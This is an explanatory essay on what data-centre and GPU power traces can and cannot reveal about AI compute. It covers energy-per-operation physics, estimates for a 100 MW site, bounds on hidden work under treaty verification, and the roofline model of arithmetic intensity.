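# Why power traces reveal computational intensity but not computational meaning

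## What a power meter records when chips compute

A power trace records the electrical power or supply current that a chip, a server or a whole building draws over time. Engineers collect traces to size cables, cooling and grid connections. Researchers in AI governance want them because a meter can sit outside the computers, so an outsider might use one to check what the machines are doing without reading anyone's code or data.

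A meter on the supply to a building gives an outsider a rough idea of the scale of computing inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, equates 10 megawatts (MW) with roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, so a reading of 100 MW would correspond to about 100,000 of them. That assumes the chips are busy. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew 1.86 kilowatts (kW) when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model. Cooling and electrical equipment also use part of the supply, and computing equipment accounts for at most about 90% of a site's load, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026). If 90 MW reaches servers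 like the one Latif and colleagues metered, the reading fits either about 91,000 busy chips or about 387,000 that are switched on but idle. Counting the chips would show which is true, but not what the busy ones are computing.

### Power, energy and operations

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. The language-model run that Latif and colleagues metered lasted eight hours and used 62 kilowatt-hours. A building drawing 100 MW uses that much in a little over two seconds.

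The usual unit for the computing itself is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, measures the compute behind a model as the number of such operations in its training. Computational intensity means how much a machine computes, either as operations per second or as a total over some period. (Arithmetic intensity is a different quantity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory.)

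Most of the operations in modern AI run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Their main task is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and to multiply two of them the chip pairs every row of the first with every column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. If the first matrix has *m* rows and *k* columns and the second has *k* rows and *n* columns, the result has *m* × *n* entries, and each takes about *k* multiplications and *k* additions, for a total of about 2*mkn* operations. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows each, that is about 137 billion. Each operation switches transistors, which uses an amount of energy that depends on the number format, the data and the voltage.

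### Training, inference and simulation

An AI model consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in steps that repeat many thousands of times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model and measures the error between the model's outputs and the desired ones. In the backward pass, it works back from the error to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered it. The optimizer update then uses these sensitivities, called gradients, to change the weights.

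The backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because each layer computes one matrix product going forward and two of the same cost in operations going backward. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who trains a model. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input *X* by its weights *W*. In the backward pass, it receives the gradient *G* of its output and multiplies it by *W* (transposed) to pass the error to the previous layer. It also multiplies *X* (transposed) by *G* to get the gradients of the weights.

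As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), about two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model that uses a trillion weights on every token therefore reaches 10²⁶ training operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

The optimizer update adds little to that count because it performs only a few operations on each weight. But it has to fetch every weight and gradient from memory and write each new weight back, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to be memory-bound, meaning limited by how fast data moves. A compute-bound phase is limited by the speed of arithmetic. While a chip waits for memory, many of its arithmetic units are idle, and its power usually falls.

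Large training runs add a communication phase, because they spread each step over many GPUs, which must combine their gradients before the next step can begin. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of high power during computing and lower power during communication that repeats about once a second. The rate of this cycle is the run's cadence.

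Inference, the use of a trained model, consists only of forward passes, which for a language model fall into two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once using large matrix multiplications, and this phase is typically compute-bound. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the model's weights from memory again but doing only a little arithmetic on them, so decode is typically memory-bound and draws less power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports measurements of an H100 serving a small language model at an average of one request every four seconds. Power rose sharply when a request arrived, stayed roughly level while the chip generated the answer, and dropped when the request was complete.

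Numerical simulation is older than both, and today it often runs on the same chips. A program represents a physical system as numbers, such as the air pressure in each cell of a grid or the positions of many stars, and updates them in small time steps. In an *n*-body simulation, one of the non-AI workloads in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the chip computes the force between the bodies, moves each body slightly, and repeats. Other simulations spend much of their time solving large systems of equations, which can involve multiplying matrices. A simulation can also have a regular cycle, then, and sometimes uses much the same arithmetic as a neural network.

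### Where a meter can sit

Electricity reaches a chip through the utility connection, transformers and backup supplies, then a rack of servers, then one server. A meter at any point on this path measures the total power drawn by everything downstream of it. How often the meter takes a reading matters as much as where it is, because it can track a repeating change in power only if it takes more than two readings per cycle.

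The closest place to measure is on the supply cables of a single GPU, where a probe gives the most detailed view of how the current varies. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds per recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe at about 200,000 readings a second and collected 23.4 hours of data. The probe measures current but not voltage, so strictly speaking it does not record power. It also does not detect the steady part of the current. Slow rhythms still show up as changes in the strength of the fast fluctuations, but the average level is missing, so the probe cannot directly measure the energy used.

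Software on the host computer can also read telemetry from sensors on the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, the amount of memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory were, and the traffic in and out of the chip. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public collection of traces, has about ten power readings a second. Vercellino and colleagues measured power at about the same rate and cite an error of about ±5% for this telemetry. Telemetry is easy to collect and covers more than power, but the operator, the party that runs the computers, also runs the software that reads the sensors. A verifier, an outside party that checks how the operator uses the computers, would therefore need some protection against false readings.

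Kimpson and colleagues expect that a meter which a verifier could add to an existing site and secure against tampering would be at the rack or building level. They expect it to take about ten readings a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. That is fast enough to follow a training cadence of about one cycle a second. Latif and colleagues logged their server's power once a minute, which is too slow to show individual steps. A facility meter also records only the total power of everything behind it. In the data centre that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, a single meter covers one main job, which takes 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and eight smaller jobs that share the rest. Power supplies and batteries between the chips and the meter can smooth away fast changes before they reach it. Kimpson and colleagues had no measured trace from a large facility, so their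 results depend on how well the simulation reproduces these effects.

### Why the question matters for AI rules

Several proposed agreements would limit the training of powerful AI models while leaving most use of existing models alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and keep current AI applications available. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring a chip starts with telling whether it is doing inference or training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden data centres. This is easier than classifying the work in a known data centre, because power draw alone is enough to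 reveal a hidden one.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how the operator of a known site could account for what its chips did and a verifier could check that account, to establish that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They thought that classifying chip activity from measures such as power was "likely difficult" with a well-resourced state as the adversary, but that it could be feasible, especially if the verifier had temporary access to the code. They wrote before the 2026 experiments that tried this kind of classification.

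Existing law also uses operation counts, though for a milder purpose. The best-known threshold, 10²⁶, comes from US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above that size from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. No federal rule has replaced it, but California has adopted the same threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

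New York's bill, as printed in January, uses the same threshold (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor has signed it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and its duties for developers have been in force since August 2025 (AI Governance Handbook, *Frontier Models*, 2026). Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption (Tech Jack Solutions).

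The California and New York laws allow large training runs but require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The developer is the one who knows how many operations a model took. California's legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology, which must review the definitions by 1 January 2027, to consider whether outsiders could verify which developers they cover. A power meter could provide such a check if a reading in watts can show how many operations the chips performed and whether they were training a model.

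### The two claims

A site's energy use sets an upper limit on how much computing its chips did. If the site used *E* joules over some period, and each operation on its chips takes at least *e* joules, then the chips performed at most *E*/*e* operations. This limit is only as good as the value of *e*, and chips can draw a great deal of power while doing far less useful arithmetic than the limit allows.

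The second claim, that power does not reveal the meaning of the computation, is too strong as it stands. It is supported by median power levels, which can be nearly the same for very different work. Latif and colleagues trained a language model and also ran a stress test on the same server, using a program that multiplies matrices continuously to push the chips to their limit. Median power was 7.97 kW in the stress test and 7.92 kW in training, a difference of less than 1%, even though training adjusted a model with 13 billion weights and the stress test only checked that the hardware worked. But a trace also records how power changes over time, and the 2026 experiments on single chips used that pattern to tell training from inference.

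The claim that power traces do not reveal computational meaning is too strong, but how much too strong depends on what "meaning" covers. The lowest level is the workload class, such as training, inference or simulation. Above that is the outcome, such as whether a training run improved the model. Some of the runs that Kimpson recorded did not, because they computed every update and then discarded it. The highest level is the purpose, which can differ even when the computation is the same. The same airflow simulation can serve an airliner manufacturer or a missile programme.

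## How energy limits the number of operations

A chip stores each bit as a voltage on a tiny piece of circuit. To change the bit it has to charge or discharge that piece, which takes energy in proportion to the piece's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the supply voltage. Only some of the bits change in any one tick of the chip's clock. Let *C* be the capacitance of all the logic on the chip, α the share of it that switches per tick, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the number of ticks per second. The chip then draws

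*P* = α*CV*²*f* + *P*₀

where the overhead *P*₀ is the power it uses whether or not it computes anything, for example through leakage in the transistors. Engineers call this the CMOS power law, after the type of circuit in almost all modern chips.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, use the law to connect power to operations. (The same three researchers simulated a data centre's power, but here they ask how much a chip computes and leave aside what kind of work it does.) If the chip completes *N* operations per tick, its operation rate is *F* = *Nf*. Replacing *f* by *F*/*N* gives

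*P* = *rF* + *P*₀, with *r* = α(*C*/*N*)*V*²

The quantity *r* is the energy per operation, which for AI chips is usually somewhere around a picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. The clock speed has dropped out, so at a given voltage an operation costs the same energy whether the chip works quickly or slowly. Over a period in which the chip performs *n* operations, it uses

*E* = *rn* + *E*₀

joules, where *r* is now an average over all the operations and *E*₀ is the overhead energy. A meter measures *E*. To work out *n*, a verifier also needs *r* and *E*₀.

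Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, ran almost 3,000 short training jobs on six GPU models. They found that power rose in a straight line with the rate of useful arithmetic as long as the work was compute-bound, but each GPU model had its own line. Using one line per GPU model predicted power with an error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (how many examples the chip processes together) reduced the error to about 1%, close to the noise in the measurements. The energy per operation therefore depends on both the chip and what it is running.

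### What sets the energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues split *r* into four factors, none of which an outside meter measures: the number format, the data values, the distance the data travels, and the voltage.

Number format matters because a chip needs wider circuits to multiply 32-bit numbers than 8-bit ones, and it can complete more 8-bit multiplications per clock tick. Data values matter because a circuit uses little energy when its bits stay the same. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran one matrix multiplication on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and changed only the numbers in the matrices. Power varied by up to 67%. The effect can also show up in speed. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that the time a matrix multiplication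 takes depends on the values in it.

Each number has to travel from memory to the arithmetic units, and the energy this takes depends on the distance. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 17.9% of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, to moving data. This movement didn't keep the arithmetic units waiting, because it happened while they were working on other numbers. But the chip was at its power limit, so the energy used to move data forced a lower clock speed and made the multiplication take longer.

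The energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage, which in turn depends on the clock speed. On the B200, Liu and colleagues found that voltage hardly changes at low speeds but climbs steeply near the top, so the last bit of speed takes a lot of extra energy. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta projected that lowering the power limit of a GB200, a chip of the same generation, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5%. It would then use about 12% less energy for the same work. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the H100 and H200, where each step up in the power limit between 500 and 700 watts added only about 10% to the speed of a matrix benchmark. The best operating point also differs between generations. According to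 *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026), the H100 and H200 have a narrower efficient range than the older A40 and A100 in molecular simulations.

These effects combine when a chip reaches its power limit, as it routinely does during large matrix multiplications. The chip then lowers its clock and voltage until its power draw is within the limit, and its power trace becomes a roughly flat line, at about 1,000 watts on the B200. Liu and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication that used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.2% sooner than the best version in Nvidia's library. Both versions perform the same number of useful operations at nearly the same power, so a meter would register that one finished sooner but not that it performed more operations per second.

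### An estimate for a 100 MW site

If the operator is honest, energy use is simple to calculate from power draw. A site that draws a steady 100 MW for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) uses 8.64 × 10¹⁴ joules.

If the site consists of eight-GPU H100 servers like the one Latif and colleagues metered, 100 MW is enough for about 79,000 GPUs. The metered server drew at most about 8.4 kW in training, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. That is 1.05 kW per GPU, including its share of the server's processors, memory and fans. Adding 20% for cooling, networks and electrical losses gives 1.26 kW per GPU.

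The next step needs the chip's peak rate. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, show where Nvidia's published figure comes from: an H100 has 132 processor blocks, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock of its matrix units reaches 1.83 billion ticks per second. The product is 989 trillion operations per second. Real training runs reach only part of this, and the usual measure is utilization, the operations that the model strictly requires divided by what the chip could do at its peak. At 40% utilization each GPU performs about 396 trillion useful operations per second, and the site performs

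79,000 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶

operations in 100 days. This is nearly three times the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws. It corresponds to 3.2 pJ per operation with all the overhead included.

The 20% for overhead may be a little low. In Meta's planning figures, a 150 MW site has room for 108,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW for each one, once the engineers set aside power for the network, storage and supporting servers. With that figure the estimate falls to 2.5 × 10²⁶. Utilization matters much more:

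| Utilization | Operations in 100 days at 100 MW |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |

All of these levels except the last match, or come close to, levels seen in practice. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, describe 35–50% as the healthy range for training, but 608 training jobs on a commercial H100 cluster averaged 25.1%. The nine largest jobs, on 5,888 GPUs each, averaged 13.6%. At that level, the 100 MW site would perform slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main phase of training on B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, and 18% including slow periods after restarts.

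The operator's own figure can also be wrong. One job in the Nvidia data had a reported utilization of 54.3% because its software miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. The corrected figure was 18.5%.

The power a chip draws is only weakly related to how well the operator is using it. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a language model on growing numbers of H100s. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, the rate of useful operations per GPU fell by 37%, because the chips spent more time waiting for data from each other. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each useful operation on the larger cluster took about 50% more energy. Enskat and Wiesner found an even weaker relation at very low utilization, where memory is the bottleneck. Their A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4% utilization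 and 307 watts at 28.1%, so power rose by 62% while utilization rose seventyfold.

Hardware and number format can also change the estimate by a factor of two or more. Meta's engineers calculated that the 150 MW site could hold 86,000 GB200s instead of the 108,000 H100s and would deliver 1.9 times the training throughput. Tao and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 trillion weights partly in an 8-bit format and reached 858 trillion useful operations per second on each B300. That is more than twice the rate the estimate assumes for an H100. An H100's peak rate doubles when it uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

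Some of the arithmetic at a large site may not be for any model. When thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange data, the sudden drop in demand can disturb the electricity grid, so Ardestani and colleagues wrote software that fills the pauses with dummy calculations that draw up to 800 watts per GPU. Energy readings include this power use. Many training runs also compute some intermediate results twice to save memory, and utilization figures usually leave out the repeats. A verifier comparing an energy reading with a legal threshold has to decide which of these operations to count.

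### How widely the energy per operation varies

The estimate assumes that the operator has truthfully reported the format, the data and the utilization. Kimpson and colleagues wanted to know how much can be inferred from a reading when the operator might be hiding work, so they first measured how much *r* can vary on one chip.

The researchers repeatedly multiplied two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on an A100. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, and the exact count is known, so they could calculate the energy per operation. They repeated the measurement for all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements, one that held the data close to the arithmetic units and one that kept fetching it from the chip's main memory.

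The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format alone, 1.88 with the data values, and 1.04 with the memory arrangement. The lowest energy was 0.786 pJ per operation, for 8-bit integers that were all zero. The highest was 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. The three factors multiply to 26.5, within 7% of the measured ratio, so they act almost independently.

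Two of these figures depend heavily on the set-up. A matrix multiplication of this size uses each number many times after fetching it, so location made little difference. A single access to main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as one to memory on the chip, and Kimpson and colleagues expect the location factor to be much larger for memory-bound work. The format factor reflects more than the width of the numbers. In 32-bit format the A100 uses its general-purpose units, whose peak rate is 1/32 of the 8-bit peak of its matrix units. The measured energy also includes idle power, which adds more energy per operation at the slower rate.

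Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the voltage factor because the computing centre did not let them set the clock speed. The chip controlled its own clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. For comparison, *EnergAIzer* (2026), a method for predicting GPU power, covers clock speeds from 510 to 1,410 MHz on another version of the A100. Kimpson and colleagues instead assume a factor of about 1.5 from general knowledge of chips, because the voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction and (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

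With a range this wide, many different workloads use the same energy. One kilojoule is enough for about 1,300 trillion operations at the low end of the range and 51 trillion at the high end. If the verifier knows that the chip used 16-bit floating-point numbers, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 pJ, but the possible number of operations still varies by a factor of two. A more accurate meter would not help, because these different workloads use the same amount of energy.

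### How much undeclared work a reading cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as a single number, β. For a given period, β is the largest amount of computation undeclared by the operator that the energy reading cannot exclude, divided by the number of operations the machine could have performed in that period at its published peak rate in the declared format. If β is 0.5, the machine might have done undeclared work equal to half its capacity without the reading showing it.

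The derivation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really took place. Undeclared work can only add energy, so the verifier has reason for suspicion only if the reading is higher than honest work could explain. The most that honest work could have used is

*r*_high × *D* + *E*_high

where *r*_high is the highest plausible energy per declared operation and *E*_high the highest plausible overhead. If the machine also performed *U* undeclared operations at *u* joules each, it actually used

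*rD* + *uU* + *E*₀

The reading stays below the alarm level as long as the second amount is no larger than the first. Solving for *U* gives

*U* ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*)*D* + (*E*_high − *E*₀)] / *u*

The right-hand side is largest when *r*, *E*₀ and *u* all have their lowest plausible values. To express the result as a share of capacity, divide by *M* and write *h* = *D*/*M* for the share that the declared work takes up. The energy cap on undeclared work is then

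*sh* + *b*

where *s* = (*r*_high − *r*_low)/*u*_low is the uncertainty about the cost of declared work, measured in units of the cheapest undeclared operation, and *b* is the uncertainty about the overhead energy divided by *u*_low × *M*. The more work the operator declares, the more room the energy cap leaves.

There is also a capacity cap, because undeclared work needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. If undeclared work can run in a faster number format, with a peak γ times that of the declared format, the machine can fit in at most

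(1 − *h*)γ

of it. Unlike the energy cap, the capacity cap falls as the operator declares more work. β is the smaller of the two caps. It is largest where they are equal, at *h* = (γ − *b*)/(*s* + γ), and its value there is

β* = γ(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + γ)

β* is what a verifier has to assume if the operator is free to choose how much work to declare.

For the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues used the 16-bit range from the matrix measurements, 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. This assumes that the verifier can confirm the format.

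To find the least energy an undeclared operation could use, they kept the declared work and the length of the period fixed, added increasing amounts of other work, and measured how much the total energy rose. The increase was almost perfectly linear, at 0.53 pJ per added 8-bit integer operation. They used the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51 pJ. This is less than the 0.786 pJ from the first experiment because it excludes the idle power, which the chip would have drawn anyway.

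The overhead range comes from 25 power readings of the idle chip. The lowest, 62.9 watts, came from a cold chip, and the highest, 96.2 watts, from one that had just finished a heavy job. Allowing 5% for meter error widens the range to 41.2 watts.

The A100's published peaks are 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. Therefore

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14

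*b* = 41.2 watts / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

γ = 624/312 = 2

and β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, which occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. A value above one is possible because 8-bit operations run faster than the 16-bit ones that define the capacity. In concrete terms, one A100 can perform 2.7 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations in a day at its peak, and in the worst case the energy reading cannot exclude 3.1 × 10¹⁹ undeclared ones.

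The derivation assumes the values of three quantities that most favour a dishonest operator, and a real chip may not be able to reach all three together. It also uses generous published peak rates. With the rates that their own programs reached, Kimpson and colleagues get 0.91. In a case they constructed on a second A100, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity passed the energy check. Given the measured ranges, the true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is a lot of hidden work for a method meant to measure how much a machine computes.

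### How added knowledge lowers the bound

A verifier who knows more than the energy total and the number format can narrow the range of possible values for *s*, *b* or γ. Kimpson and colleagues calculated β* for a series of cumulative additions to the verifier's knowledge.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | What changes | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Energy total; declared work ran in its declared format | – | 1.16 |
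| Cost of the declared work, from running it again | uncertainty about declared work falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles two measured AI workloads | cheapest undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm throughout | overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The largest absolute drop comes from rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware, which shows how much energy it uses with the real data. The result applies to the operator's chips only if the two sets of hardware behave alike. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, found agreement within 2–3%, or 0.02–0.04 pJ, and assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ. If the verifier had to use a different make of chip and the gap were 0.2 pJ, β* would be about 0.54.

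Rerunning the work also helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed, and therefore the voltage, at which the operator's chips ran. Otherwise the unknown voltage adds back a factor of about 1.5 and β* stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues discuss chips that report their clock speed in a way outsiders can trust, sites that lock the clock speed as a matter of policy, and antennas that detect it from the chips' radio emissions, but they consider none of these ready for use. For now, the drop from 1.16 to 0.34 is a calculation of what a future verifier could achieve.

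The drop to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work. The lowest-energy undeclared operations in the first row multiply zeros by zeros, which is useless. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured one layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, converted mostly to 8-bit integers and running on ordinary text. In two configurations it used at least 2.53 and 3.16 pJ per added operation. Useful hidden work would probably take energy in this range, but Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that two configurations of one layer cannot rule out useful computation that takes less.

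The last step is easier to accept because a chip that is busy for the whole period cannot have the idle power of a cold chip, so the verifier can rule out the lowest values for overhead. Overhead still makes up about 70% of the remaining 0.059. If a trusted sensor measured overhead directly, β* would be about 0.03.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who assumes that the hidden work is AI training in a 16-bit format, on the grounds that nobody trains a leading model in 8-bit integers. This assumption reduces γ to 1 and lowers the starting value of β* from 1.16 to 0.66. It is reasonable for the A100, but newer chips also have 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which developers use for training. Tao and colleagues used an 8-bit floating-point format for their largest model, and Pedersen and colleagues monitored a 6,144-GPU training run that mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.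 On the GB200, the 4-bit peak is four times the 16-bit peak. If *s* and *b* stayed at their A100 values, γ = 4 would raise β* from 1.16 to about 1.56. They would probably change, but it is hard to know in which direction without measurements on newer chips.

Other limits of the study make the bound itself uncertain. All the chips were A100s in one cluster. The clock speed hardly varied during the measurements, so an operator who can set it freely could vary the energy per operation more widely, which would raise β*. The energy readings came from the chip's own sensor, and Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it on this model. Such sensors seem to be good when nobody tampers with them. Enskat and Wiesner compared the sensor readings of two other GPUs with those of an external meter and found an almost perfectly linear relation. A verifier would want an external meter, however, and this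 would also measure the power used by conversion and cooling, which widens the overhead range. External readings need calibration too. At Meta's site, the readings from the rack power supplies were consistently higher than those from more accurate instruments.

Kimpson and colleagues also leave open how to extend the result to a whole site. The formula covers one chip, and an operator with thousands of them can decide which chips do the declared work and how busy each one is. Multiplying 1.16 by a data centre's capacity would therefore be unjustified.

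The bound uses only the total energy. How power changes over time might rule out some explanations, since real chips cannot change speed or load arbitrarily, but it is more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing.

### With and without a cooperative operator

Even if the operator does not cooperate, the metered power limits how many operations the site could have performed. If every H100 at the 100 MW site ran at its full 8-bit peak for 100 days, with the same power per server, the site would perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, five times the honest estimate. By the same calculation, a site with these servers needs at least 7.4 MW to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so one that drew 1 MW could not have reached that total in that time. Calculating this limit requires no access to the computers, but it requires knowing the most efficient hardware the operator could have. Meta's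 figures suggest that GB200s would need roughly half the power for the same amount of training.

Energy use does not set a comparable minimum on the number of useful operations, because chips also draw power when they are idle, waiting for data, or running filler.

A cooperative operator can supply the chip model, number format, batch size and operation count, and the verifier can check whether the power reading is consistent with them. Liu and colleagues predicted the energy of programs on a B200 with an average error of 0.69% when they had the chip's own counts of its operations and data transfers. The error grows if the verifier works backwards from power to operations, because much of the power is overhead. On Enskat and Wiesner's A100, each extra percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts, and a single linear fit across all formats and batch sizes had an average error of 11%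 in predicting power. At 307 watts, an 11% error is 34 watts, equivalent to 7.5 points of utilization, when the chip was running at only 28%. A 1% error would be equivalent to about 0.7 points. How accurately a power trace measures computational intensity, whether to within a few percent or only a factor of several, therefore depends mostly on what the operator discloses and whether the verifier can confirm it.

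## The argument that dense matrix arithmetic looks alike

Even an exact count of operations would not show what kind of work a chip did. The usual explanation is that AI and science run on the same arithmetic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to monitor and control AI chips and writes that power monitoring alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Ansari doesn't derive this, but the reasoning behind the common view has four steps:

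1. Training, inference and scientific simulation all consist largely of dense matrix multiplication. (In a dense matrix few entries are zero, so the chip has to process all of them.)
2. The power that a multiplication draws depends on its size, its number format and the hardware, not on what anyone wants the result for.
3. So the three kinds of work produce the same power traces.
4. So a power trace cannot tell them apart.

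The fourth statement follows from the first three, but the first three are not all true. Most climate codes do little dense matrix multiplication, and two programs that perform the same multiplications can still have very different traces.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and either job can hold up the other. The roofline model describes this with two properties of the chip, its peak rate *P* in operations per second and its memory bandwidth *B* in bytes per second, and one property of the program, its arithmetic intensity *I* in operations per byte. The program can run at no more than

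min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

operations per second. On a graph against *I*, this limit climbs in a straight line and then goes flat, like one side of a roof. The corner is the break-even point, *I* = *P*/*B*. A program below it is memory-bound and a program above it is compute-bound. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the model to compare many kinds of AI chip. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the version with 80 GB of memory moves about 2.04 trillion bytes per second, so its break-even point is about 153 operations per byte.

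To multiply an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix, the chip has to read both and write the result, which moves *mk* + *kn* + *mn* numbers for 2*mkn* operations. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) uses this count in its roofline calculation. For square matrices with 4,096 rows and two bytes per number, the chip moves about 101 million bytes and performs 137 billion operations, or 1,365 per byte. This ratio is a best case because it assumes that each number moves between the chip and memory only once. For square 16-bit matrices with *n* rows, the ratio is *n*/3, so the multiplication becomes compute-bound on an A100 at about 460 rows.

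Training routinely performs multiplications of this size. In Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 recordings, most models trained on eight sequences of 512 tokens at once, for a total of 4,096 tokens. A layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix therefore performs the same multiplication as in the example. Prefill does too when the prompt is 4,096 tokens long.

Decode uses the same weights, but to generate a token for a single request, the chip multiplies each weight matrix by one column of numbers instead of thousands. Each two-byte weight is used in only one multiplication and one addition per token, or about one operation per byte.

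Many climate and fluid codes are based on stencils, which compute the new value in each grid cell from the old values in that cell and its neighbours. A simple three-dimensional stencil adds up the six neighbouring values, multiplies the sum and the cell's own value by constants, and adds the two results, which takes eight operations. If the chip keeps the neighbours' values in on-chip memory, it reads one number from main memory and writes one back per cell. In double precision, the 64-bit format that much scientific software uses, that is 16 bytes, so the stencil performs about 0.5 operations per byte.

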